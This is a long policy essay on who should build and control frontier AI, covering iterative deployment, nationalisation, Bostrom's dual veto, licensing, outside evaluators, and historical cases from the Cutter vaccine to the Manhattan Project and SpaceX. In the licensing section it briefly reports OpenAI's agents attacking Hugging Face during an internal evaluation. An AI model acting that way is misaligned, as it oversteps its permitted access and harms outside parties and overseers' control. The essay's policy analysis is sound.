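OpenAI first staged a release in this way in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model much larger and more capable than its predecessor. In February it published only a smaller version, citing concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It then released larger versions in stages, so outsiders could study a weaker model while the strongest remained closed.

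OpenAI made the practice a general doctrine in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It proposed to deploy successively more powerful systems so that people, governments and institutions could adapt gradually and society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". The company wrote that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about the field had been wrong. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example if releases empowered malicious users, disrupted society or accelerated an unsafe race.

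Three months later, OpenAI made an exception for the most dangerous systems. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compares superintelligence to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and concludes that "we can't just be reactive". It proposes an international inspectorate for projects above a high capability threshold, with no licences or compulsory audits below it. One way it mentions to coordinate developers is for major governments to set up a project that existing efforts would join.

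By 2025, OpenAI had more confidence in learning from release. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump and now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If AI improves by steps, each model's failures are a good guide to the next model, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", whereas years of experience with weak models may reveal little about a strong one that arrives in a jump. The company now attributes its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to the old view. For models too risky to release widely, it would consider limiting access to trusted users, or releasing only the tools the AI had produced.

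Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", as Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment. His account fits the events better, since OpenAI did release the model in stages and learn from them. A company that sees a past precaution as an overreaction may also take fewer precautions next time.

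*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, went further. It argues that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them. The plan assumes, among other things, that progress will be steady. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and in 2023 it thought that AI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

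OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but with more conditions. In October 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reported that he expected those harms "as society figures out the resilience", language close to Wildavsky's, but would not accept "really catastrophic risk" such as a serious loss of control. At a New York conference in November, he said contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that he also called the race between developers "in the fog of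 war" a bad thing and asked for more caution.

At the end of that month, the company moved closer to the precautionary principle with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a series of capability thresholds. Developers would bear the burden of proof at each threshold and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing it. At the first, they would have to show mainly that people can still monitor the model. Firms would continue to learn by trial and error between thresholds.

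### Thierer's case against government ownership

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the argument from discovery against nationalisation in June 2026. Senator Sanders had just published his plan for public ownership, and some Trump administration officials had held early talks with developers about the government taking shares or profits. Thierer opposes both full ownership and partial stakes because either would let officials direct decisions that he wants competition to settle.

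Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms to support, which technical approaches to fund and which uses to permit. Thierer thinks they would protect what already exists, because agencies are good at preserving structures and bad at disrupting them. He credits permissionless innovation with the success of the American internet industry, and notes that the public had never heard of some leading AI firms a few years ago.

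Thierer's main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares in the United States. In 1971 the economist Alfred Kahn warned that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later recruited him to deal with the problem at the Board. Kahn decided that the airlines' influence was too entrenched for reform and worked with Congress to abolish the agency. Thierer sees the same pattern in broadcasting and telecommunications, where licences and controls on prices and entry sheltered monopolies and deprived consumers of new options. He also cites OECD reports that politicians interfere in state-owned enterprises and use them for patronage and political finance.

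Thierer adds that state direction would weaken the United States against China, because private investment and competition made the country a technological leader. He is equally concerned about speech, because a government that owned part of an AI developer could press it to change its models' answers to political questions. The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. The commission owned none of those broadcasters, so the example counts against discretionary licensing as much as against ownership.

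The airline example proves less, because the Board regulated fares and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulated safety and continued to do so after Congress freed the airlines to compete. Kahn's reform therefore supports letting private firms compete under public safety inspection, but it is not a reason to remove that inspection.

Thierer proposes broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, or rules that do not single out AI, as alternatives to ownership. In congressional testimony, Thierer quoted a statement that existing discrimination and data security laws cover AI systems. Taxes would meet the demand to share the wealth, and ordinary law can punish a firm whose product discriminates. Neither would do much about a model that could cause a catastrophe on its first day of use, because most such laws apply after someone has been harmed.

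Others on the American right accept more direction from the White House. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall in November 2026, prefers the developers' voluntary safety accord with Trump to years of rulemaking. But he also wants a second accord that commits them to using at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve the public. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40 percent to run models for users and direct the rest towards AI that builds its own successors. A company that keeps its strongest models for internal research learns little from customers, so the case for early release does not apply to that work.

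### What the argument needs

Early release makes a technology safer only if its failures are visible, attributable, correctable and small enough to recover from. It does not make a technology safer when errors spread through a whole system, the danger Wildavsky and Weiner warned about. A pathogen designed with AI could cause such a failure in a single use.

Someone also has to notice the failure and trace it to its cause. When a chatbot gives a rude answer, the user sees it, and the company can check its logs to find which version wrote it. But a fraud victim may never find out that a model wrote the message, and then neither the developer nor a court can learn from it. Tracing the harm also gives the firm a reason to fix the fault, since it faces no penalty if nobody can connect the harm to its product.

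Firms have to correct a flaw before the harm spreads and before the next release makes the lesson obsolete. In 2026, OpenAI released new model families two or three months apart. If a flaw takes four months to surface, customers will already be using a successor that may share it, and engineers may already have used the flawed model to help build the model after that.

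## The case for private builders under binding public control

When a flaw can spread faster than its developer can correct it, someone has to be able to block the product before release. Some writers would give that power to a public authority and let private firms develop the technology. They think firms build better than agencies do, but they do not want firms alone to decide what is safe.

### Two consents

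Under this arrangement, a risky step goes ahead only if both the company and the government accept it, whereas a state programme needs only the government's consent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), calls the two-party requirement a "dual veto". Both kinds of refusal occurred in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon in a dispute and the government limited new commercial models.

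A second consent helps most when the company and the government judge independently. Suppose each would mistakenly approve one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only one in a hundred. If the government just reads the company's test results, it repeats the company's mistakes, and the rate stays close to one in ten. A second consent also blocks more safe models. If each party mistakenly refuses one safe model in ten, and these mistakes are also unrelated, together they block 19 in a hundred.

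A veto does not help when both parties want the same dangerous thing, such as a quick release to stay ahead of China. Competition also weakens the company's veto, since a rival may sell a product that the company refuses to sell. Bostrom sees this as a reason to have very few AGI companies, though he takes no final position on the number.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's model, open global investment, uses ordinary company law to create the double veto. One or more companies would develop AGI, people all over the world could buy their shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. He thinks the present industry already roughly fits this description, so he is partly arguing against nationalising it.

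In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells three classes of share. All three earn profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes. Some Class C shares would go to founders. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration, but under such a scheme a shareholder's voting power could differ greatly from their share of the profits. If 1 percent of the shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have about 91 percent of the votes.

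Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20 percent of the company. A state that shares in the profits has less reason to sabotage the project or race against it. Bostrom concedes that this would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today. US law is another obstacle, because a federal committee reviews foreign investments and can block them on security grounds.

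The US government would keep strong powers over the company. It could forbid a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. If it wanted only one AGI project, it could require a licence and grant one only to that company.

In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Because investors might not believe a promise, Bostrom suggests ways to deter the government from breaking it. The company could keep its patents in overseas holding companies and some of its model weights and data centres abroad. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to data centres inside the United States, which would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. If nine governments held keys and messages from four were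 needed, at least six would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. Bostrom also expects politicians and wealthy people who own shares to resist confiscation, and compares them to the prominent local families whom multinationals recruit as co-investors in unstable countries.

### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom argues that open share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, based on the figure of 0.89 for all wealth. He calculates about 0.96 for a nationalised American project.

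The second figure follows from population alone. If a fraction *s* of humanity owns the whole project in equal parts and everyone else owns nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *s*. Americans are 4.2 percent of humanity, which gives 0.958. China and India each have between 17 and 18 percent, so a Chinese state project would have a coefficient of about 0.83, clearly more equal than open share ownership. A joint project of the United States and the European Union would be roughly as equal as open share ownership. The formula ignores how well a government represents its citizens. Bostrom assumes that Americans would have equal influence over their project, an assumption he calls optimistic.

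The figure for shares has a different weakness, because it describes all the world's stocks rather than the ownership of AI companies. Founders and early investors hold large stakes in these companies, and Bostrom notes that a few people control Alphabet and Meta. He also uses a single number for both profits and influence, though the share classes he describes can give a shareholder different portions of each.

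Nationalisation and open investment also favour different people. In the United States the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, so an American with no savings would gain from nationalisation and lose from open investment, while the opposite is true for a Dutch pension fund. The comparison does support Bostrom's simpler point that an American state project would give 95.8 percent of humanity no ownership.

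### Regulating a firm without seizing it

Bostrom asks the same government to regulate a company firmly and to reassure investors that it will never nationalise the company. These aims conflict because a safety order can destroy as much value as a seizure. If officials halted AGI Corp's work for two years, its shareholders might lose most of their money even though they kept all their shares. They would want protection against that too, and the company's lawyers would probably argue that any expensive order amounted to confiscation.

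Some of Bostrom's safeguards for investors would also obstruct safety regulators. Storing weights abroad makes it harder for the US government to shut them down as well as to confiscate them, and every additional site gives thieves another target. Foreign governments that held the keys to American data centres could use them in a trade dispute as well as in a dispute over property.

Wide share ownership has the same double effect. Bostrom favours it because investors would resist confiscation, but they could just as easily resist a pause. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, an op-ed on the progressive news site Common Dreams warned that once pension and index funds held the stock, millions of investors would fight any proposal to slow AI down. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and could not cancel about 80 percent of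 that, so a pause would leave it paying for machines it could not fully use.

A government could reduce the conflict by promising not to take the shares while reserving the right to refuse particular steps on grounds listed in advance. Investors could then estimate the risk, but officials might lack the power to act on a danger missing from the list. Bostrom shares Aschenbrenner's doubt that written rules could keep up, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company or even a formal partnership. But closer work between officials and managers makes each side's consent less independent of the other's.

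### Licensing

A licence gives the public authority a direct veto. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He had previously supported only disclosure laws, arguing that nobody yet knew which tests would catch the real dangers. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do to computer security.

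Under his proposal, developers would have to get outside testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic could afford the tests more easily than a new company could, so the proposal also serves its interests.

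The op-ed in Common Dreams based the case for licensing on company law. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. The state can justify this privilege when insurance or a compensation fund covers the harm a company does to others. No fund could pay for a catastrophe, so the law has to act beforehand. The op-ed called on Congress to require frontier developers to obtain a federal licence before selling shares, citing the 1954 law that opened nuclear power to licensed private firms. It also proposed that the licensing authority have the power to order a pause that no computing contract could override. No such law was in place when Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

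Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opposes advance approval. According to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, he would let companies develop products and rely on the enforcement of existing laws when something goes wrong. He said he did not know what regulation would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A licence for release would not have prevented it, because OpenAI's agents attacked during an internal evaluation. A licence covering training and internal use might have, if it had required OpenAI to prove beforehand that the agents could not get out. Such a licence would cover much more of a company's daily research, where delay does the most harm.

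### Control, income and conflicts of interest

Other proposals would give the public a share of the industry's property or profits, but only some of them would let anyone stop a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Can the public side refuse a training run or release? | Does the state profit as an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes, on the grounds the law lists | No |
| Price-regulated private utility | Not usually; it controls prices and service | No |
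| Public ownership of computing power | Yes, if developers have no other supplier | Possibly, from fees |
| Golden share | Yes, if its terms cover the decision | No |
| Non-voting shares | No | Yes |
| Small stake without a board seat | No | Yes |
| Sanders's 50 percent stake | Yes, through votes and directors | Yes |

*Why we need a TVA for AI*, by the business professor Sung-jae Kim, draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford bid for a federal dam site on the Tennessee River and promised a city with a million jobs. Congress rejected the bid, and the Authority, created later, extended public control over the region's power. Kim reports calls for a similar government role in computing capacity, electricity and data. A state that owned most of the computing power could refuse to provide it for a training run.

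In the more common form of utility, a private company serves everyone at prices that a commission sets, usually to allow a fair return on its investment. This would reduce the reward for rushing out a model, but it would reward building more data centres, and controlling prices would not make a dangerous model safe.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both control over AI companies and income from them. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promised equal representation on company boards.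 With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block a decision but not impose one, so they and the other shareholders would each hold a veto inside the company.

How much control the public would get depends on the drafting. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that the companies would have to issue new shares equal to 50 percent of those outstanding. On a literal reading, a company with 100 shares would issue 50 more, and the public would own 50 out of 150, or a third. It would have to issue 100 to give the public half.

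The payments create a conflict of interest, because commissioners who blocked a lucrative but dangerous product would be cutting every voter's payment. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5 percent would give each American a little over $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that the money would come from company dividends, although Sanders admitted that many AI firms make no profit. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites approvingly, holds at most 10 percent of any public company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

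The stakes that the Trump administration discussed in 2026 would have given it much less control. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a 5 percent holding. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He had in mind the government's investment in the chipmaker Intel. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel came without a board seat.

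Even a small stake can distort regulation. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, 5 percent would be worth $70 billion. If a safety order cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. Governments already gain from company profits through taxes, but a general tax treats competitors alike, whereas a shareholder in OpenAI gains when OpenAI beats a rival. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration acquired its stakes without congressional approval.

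A golden share avoids the financial conflict because it carries a veto over certain decisions and need not pay a dividend. But if its terms are loose, officials can use it for other purposes, as they did at U.S. Steel.

### The Cutter vaccine

In 1955 a private manufacturer and the federal government both approved a polio vaccine that caused polio. On April 12, scientists announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine, made from virus killed with formaldehyde, had worked in a trial involving more than a million schoolchildren. Parents were desperate for it, and a charity had ordered doses before the results were known. Federal advisers met for about two hours, and the government licensed several manufacturers the same day, including Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California.

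Cutter had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysis in vaccinated children, often in the injected arm. On April 27 the company recalled its vaccine at the government's request. The vaccine caused tens of thousands of mild infections, paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Some victims were unvaccinated and caught the virus from vaccinated children.

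The double veto failed because the government's consent depended on the manufacturers' evidence. During the trial, the manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and a government laboratory had all tested the vaccine, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own records. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, had seen Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys and told her superiors, but the advisers who recommended the licence did not hear of it.

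The government responded by strengthening the regulator and leaving production in private hands. In May it suspended the whole vaccination programme, and its scientists inspected each manufacturer and tightened the tests. Later that year it created the Division of Biologics Standards, with a much larger staff. Vaccination resumed, and annual polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962. This is good evidence that private production can work under a competent public inspector. But the regulator could contain the failure it learned from by recalling bottles, and a regulator of AI might not be able to contain a failure in 
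time to learn from it.

A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still made it pay compensation, because the vaccine was not what the company had implicitly promised. Amodei now wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the blogger thezvi. If that were the only rule, the Cutter families could have lost.

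### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September 2026 proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* addresses the regulator's dependence on the company's evidence. Every frontier developer would admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and report incidents. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, because a test of the finished model can miss a fault that the training records would reveal. Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei asked governments to require it of the other developers.

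Amodei compares the AI evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Bank supervisors work for a public authority that can order changes, whereas METR and the other evaluators get access by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. Even supervisors with legal powers can act too late. Federal Reserve staff identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not make the bank fix them in time.

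According to thezvi, who supports the idea, access has also fallen short of the promise. Companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of what an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require companies to give fuller access and evaluators to send serious findings straight to the licensing authority, so that a warning like Eddy's would reach the people deciding whether to approve the product.

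## Which form develops technology faster

The Manhattan Project is the best-known evidence that a government can develop a dangerous technology quickly. President Roosevelt approved a full programme in June 1942, and the US Army tested a bomb about three years later, on July 16, 1945. The project cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 prices, and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80 percent of the money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs.

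### How the Manhattan Project saved time

Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Until then, the project's orders for scarce materials had a priority rating of AA-3, the same as an ordinary explosives plant's. Within days Groves obtained the power to use AAA, an emergency rating that let him put his orders ahead of other war work.

Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project's plants. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project's speed therefore does not show that civil servants build faster than companies.

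Groves had to plan the production plants before anyone knew how much material they needed to make. In October 1942 he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount required for one bomb, and they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. By November the project's leaders had decided to move directly from research to full-scale production. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction only in December.

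*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) explains that the leaders of the Manhattan Project pursued several solutions at once because nobody could write a reliable plan. They worked on two bomb materials because each had a drawback. Uranium-235 was fairly well understood but very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, while plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. They also built two kinds of uranium plant and studied two main bomb designs. James Conant, one of the officials overseeing the work, warned that discarding a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

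By the spring of 1944 this had led to a crisis. Neither kind of uranium plant was enriching the metal enough, and the simpler bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, moved most of the laboratory's staff to the other design, implosion, which used explosives to crush a plutonium core. Groves revived a third way of enriching uranium that the project had rejected, and gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of a Navy test plant. Engineers then connected the three processes in series, so that each fed partly enriched uranium to the next. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium route.

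The project therefore owed much of its speed to trial and error, the method that supporters of commercial rapid iteration recommend. Groves controlled all the routes and could combine them, which gave him an advantage over a market, where rival companies guard their methods from each other. But Lenfle studied a single successful project with almost unlimited money, so his account cannot show how often the approach works.

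The three-year figure also leaves out the government's slow start. Almost six years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the first test.

### Why several attempts can be faster than one

The economist Richard Nelson used the bomb project to illustrate a general argument about when it is worthwhile for research projects to develop competing designs at the same time. He made the argument in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and published it in a journal in 1961.

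Suppose that each of n routes has a probability p of success and that the routes are independent, so the failure of one does not change the chances of the others. Each route fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With three routes at 40 percent each, the chance that all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, which leaves a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

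A team that tried the same three routes one after another would also have a 78 percent chance of success, but would usually take longer. If each attempt took two years and the team stopped at the first success, it would make 1.96 attempts on average and spend nearly four years on them. Running all three at once would take two years. The sponsor would pay for about one extra attempt to save about two years, which is worthwhile in a war but may not be in peacetime.

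Each additional route adds less to the overall chance of success. If each has a 40 percent chance of working, the second raises the overall chance by 24 percentage points, the third by 14 and the fourth by 9. According to Lenfle, RAND's researchers likewise concluded that the benefit falls quickly beyond three or four attempts.

The routes also have to differ in ways that affect whether they succeed. If three AI companies train similar models on similar data, a flaw in the shared approach could make them all fail, and the chance that at least one succeeds would stay close to 40 percent. A market does not guarantee variety, since investors may all favour the same design.

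Nelson thought parallel development suited projects that needed a large technical advance, had no obvious best route, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met the first two conditions but not the third, because Groves built full-sized plants for competing processes. Building these plants in parallel saved time, but few companies could have afforded to do it.

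### What Falcon 9 cost

The best-known comparison favouring private firms concerns Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX developed partly to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA analysts entered the rocket's weight and technical details into a computer model based on the costs of earlier projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) put the cost at $3.977 billion under the agency's usual methods and $1.695 billion under a more commercial approach. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million, plus about $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, some of whose technology Falcon 9 reused. NASA verified those figures, according to an official report quoted in Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

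NASA later reduced its estimate, which had implied that SpaceX was ten times cheaper. Its staff had visited the company and learned that Falcon 9 used more existing hardware than they had assumed. The revised estimates were $1.383 billion for a traditional cost-plus project and $443 million for a fixed-price one, a ratio of about three to one.

About half of the remaining gap arises because the cost-plus estimate includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected costs, which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Much of the rest comes from the analysts' assumptions that the fixed-price project would have stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight, while the cost-plus project would have changing requirements, a less efficient team and government oversight. The analysts can use the model to estimate the cost of those differences, but not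 to show that private ownership causes them.

SpaceX's actual spending is stronger evidence, because the rocket flew and cost the company close to the lower estimate. SpaceX attributed the low cost to a smaller workforce, less infrastructure and making more parts itself. It calculated that each dollar paid to an outside supplier really cost it $3 to $5, because of overhead and profit at firms further down the supply chain.

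The comparison holds the rocket constant but changes the contract, the oversight, the organisation and the staff at once. It also provides little evidence about speed, since NASA's estimates did not depend on a schedule. According to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*, Elon Musk said SpaceX took four and a half years to get from a blank sheet to the first launch. NASA did not build its version of the rocket, so there is no development time to compare with that figure.

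Public money also helped. Between 2006 and 2011, NASA paid SpaceX $396 million towards Falcon 9 and the Dragon cargo capsule, while the company invested $454 million, by Zapata's count. NASA also funded Rocketplane Kistler, which dropped out early. Judging the commercial approach by Falcon 9 alone leaves out the cost of that failure.

Later evidence is mixed. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes an analysis which found that NASA's direct payments to launch providers rose by 4 percent a year, so low development costs need not mean low launch costs for the government. A study described in Futurism's *Government Efficiency* found that private builders were cheaper for low-risk spacecraft but no cheaper for the most important ones. This may be because firms save money mainly where the customer accepts less checking.

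### Two companies on the same terms

In 2014 NASA gave Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the space station. Boeing received $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020 and now flies them routinely for NASA and other customers, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Still No Date for Starliner’s Next Flight* reports.

Boeing's capsule, Starliner, has still not entered regular service. Its only flight with astronauts, in 2024, had problems serious enough that NASA brought them home in a SpaceX capsule. By February 2025 Boeing had absorbed $2 billion in extra costs. In November 2025, the company and NASA cut the number of planned flights from six to four.

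NASA (2026) announced in September that it wanted to add crewed Starliner missions again. Boeing first has to test its repairs on a flight without a crew. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) expected that test in December or January. A month later, Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026) gave January 2027 for the test and 2028 for the next crewed flight. If Boeing keeps to this schedule, its next astronauts will fly eight years after SpaceX's first.

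The two contracts had the same customer, starting year, destination and pricing method. But SpaceX had experience from flying its cargo capsule to the station since 2012, and Boeing received over 60 percent more money. Even so, the results show that development times at two private firms can differ by many years under the same form of contract. Someone comparing one agency with one company could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of public or private control.

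The contracts also illustrate Nelson's argument, because NASA paid for two attempts and one worked. If it had chosen only Boeing, the United States would now have no spacecraft of its own to carry crews to the station.

NASA may also lose its successful crew capsule. Brumfiel reports in *SpaceX's giant rocket may leave NASA in the dust* that SpaceX plans to wind down Falcon 9, the rocket that launches the capsule, and move its engineers to the much larger Starship. NASA has bought enough flights to last through 2028, but the International Space Station is due to operate until 2030. SpaceX earned about $2.1 billion from launches in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $12.8 billion from its Starlink internet service. A private firm can deliver a technology quickly and then stop supplying it when another business pays better.

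### The genome race

A public project and a private company raced to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project, which the US government funded together with foreign partners, began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, later named Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in three years for a tenth of the cost or less.

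The public project's scientists divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each one belonged, and then read them one by one. Celera's scientists broke the whole genome into small random fragments, read them, and used computers to fit them together. This saved the time needed to map large pieces but made the final assembly harder, because the genome contains many long, nearly identical passages.

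Within months of Venter's announcement, the public project brought its deadline forward to 2003. In March 1999 its leaders promised a rough draft by the following spring. The two groups announced their drafts together at the White House on June 26, 2000, and the public project completed a more accurate version in April 2003.

Celera produced a draft about two years after its launch, while the public project took ten years. But Celera started with methods and knowledge that public money had helped create. It also combined its data with the public project's, which scientists posted online every day, though it shared its own less freely. The public project's leaders later argued that Celera could not have assembled its draft without this help, which Celera's scientists disputed. The budgets are hard to compare too, because the public project's $3 billion also paid for mapping, studies of other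 species and new technology.

Both sides in the race sequenced the same genome, largely with the same machines, because Celera's parent company sold them to both. They differed in their starting points, the data available to them and the quality of their finished products. The clearest lesson is that a rival can speed up a state programme, although faster sequencing machines arrived at about the same time and explain some of the speed-up.

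### Money and computing power for AI

In 1942 hardly anyone except a government could have paid for Hanford and Oak Ridge. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. The US federal government spends about $200 billion a year on all research and development, and NASA's budget is about $25 billion.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that NASA's spending at the height of the Apollo programme was 0.8 percent of US economic output, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Today, 0.8 percent would be about $244 billion a year. Four companies already spend more than that, but on competing projects and on many services besides training AI.

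The Genesis Mission, the government's programme to apply AI to science, is much smaller in both purpose and cost. Argonne National Laboratory is to host two AI supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle. Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned new systems for 2026 and 2028, and a laboratory in Princeton is making a computer replica of its main fusion experiment. The mission does not merge the AI companies, take over their chips or set up a government laboratory to build AGI. Critics complain that it diverts existing research money, and that officials gave scientists only six weeks to write proposals, which received no peer review.

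Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national AI project could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool the country's AI chips and that investment would reach the level of the Apollo programme. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second method, based on the growth of Nvidia's sales, gave the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote and 10,000 times the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

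Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could give the project priority.

They estimated that the national project would bring this scale forward by about two years. Pooling existing chips would provide about one of those years without extra money, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. Private companies might reach a similar scale later. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, could support training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

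The estimate concerns the size of a training run, and a larger run may not bring a proportional gain in ability. Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for smaller experiments before they risk an enormous run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. No such project had begun by December 2026, so the government could now meet the 2027 date only by pooling chips that companies own or have ordered.

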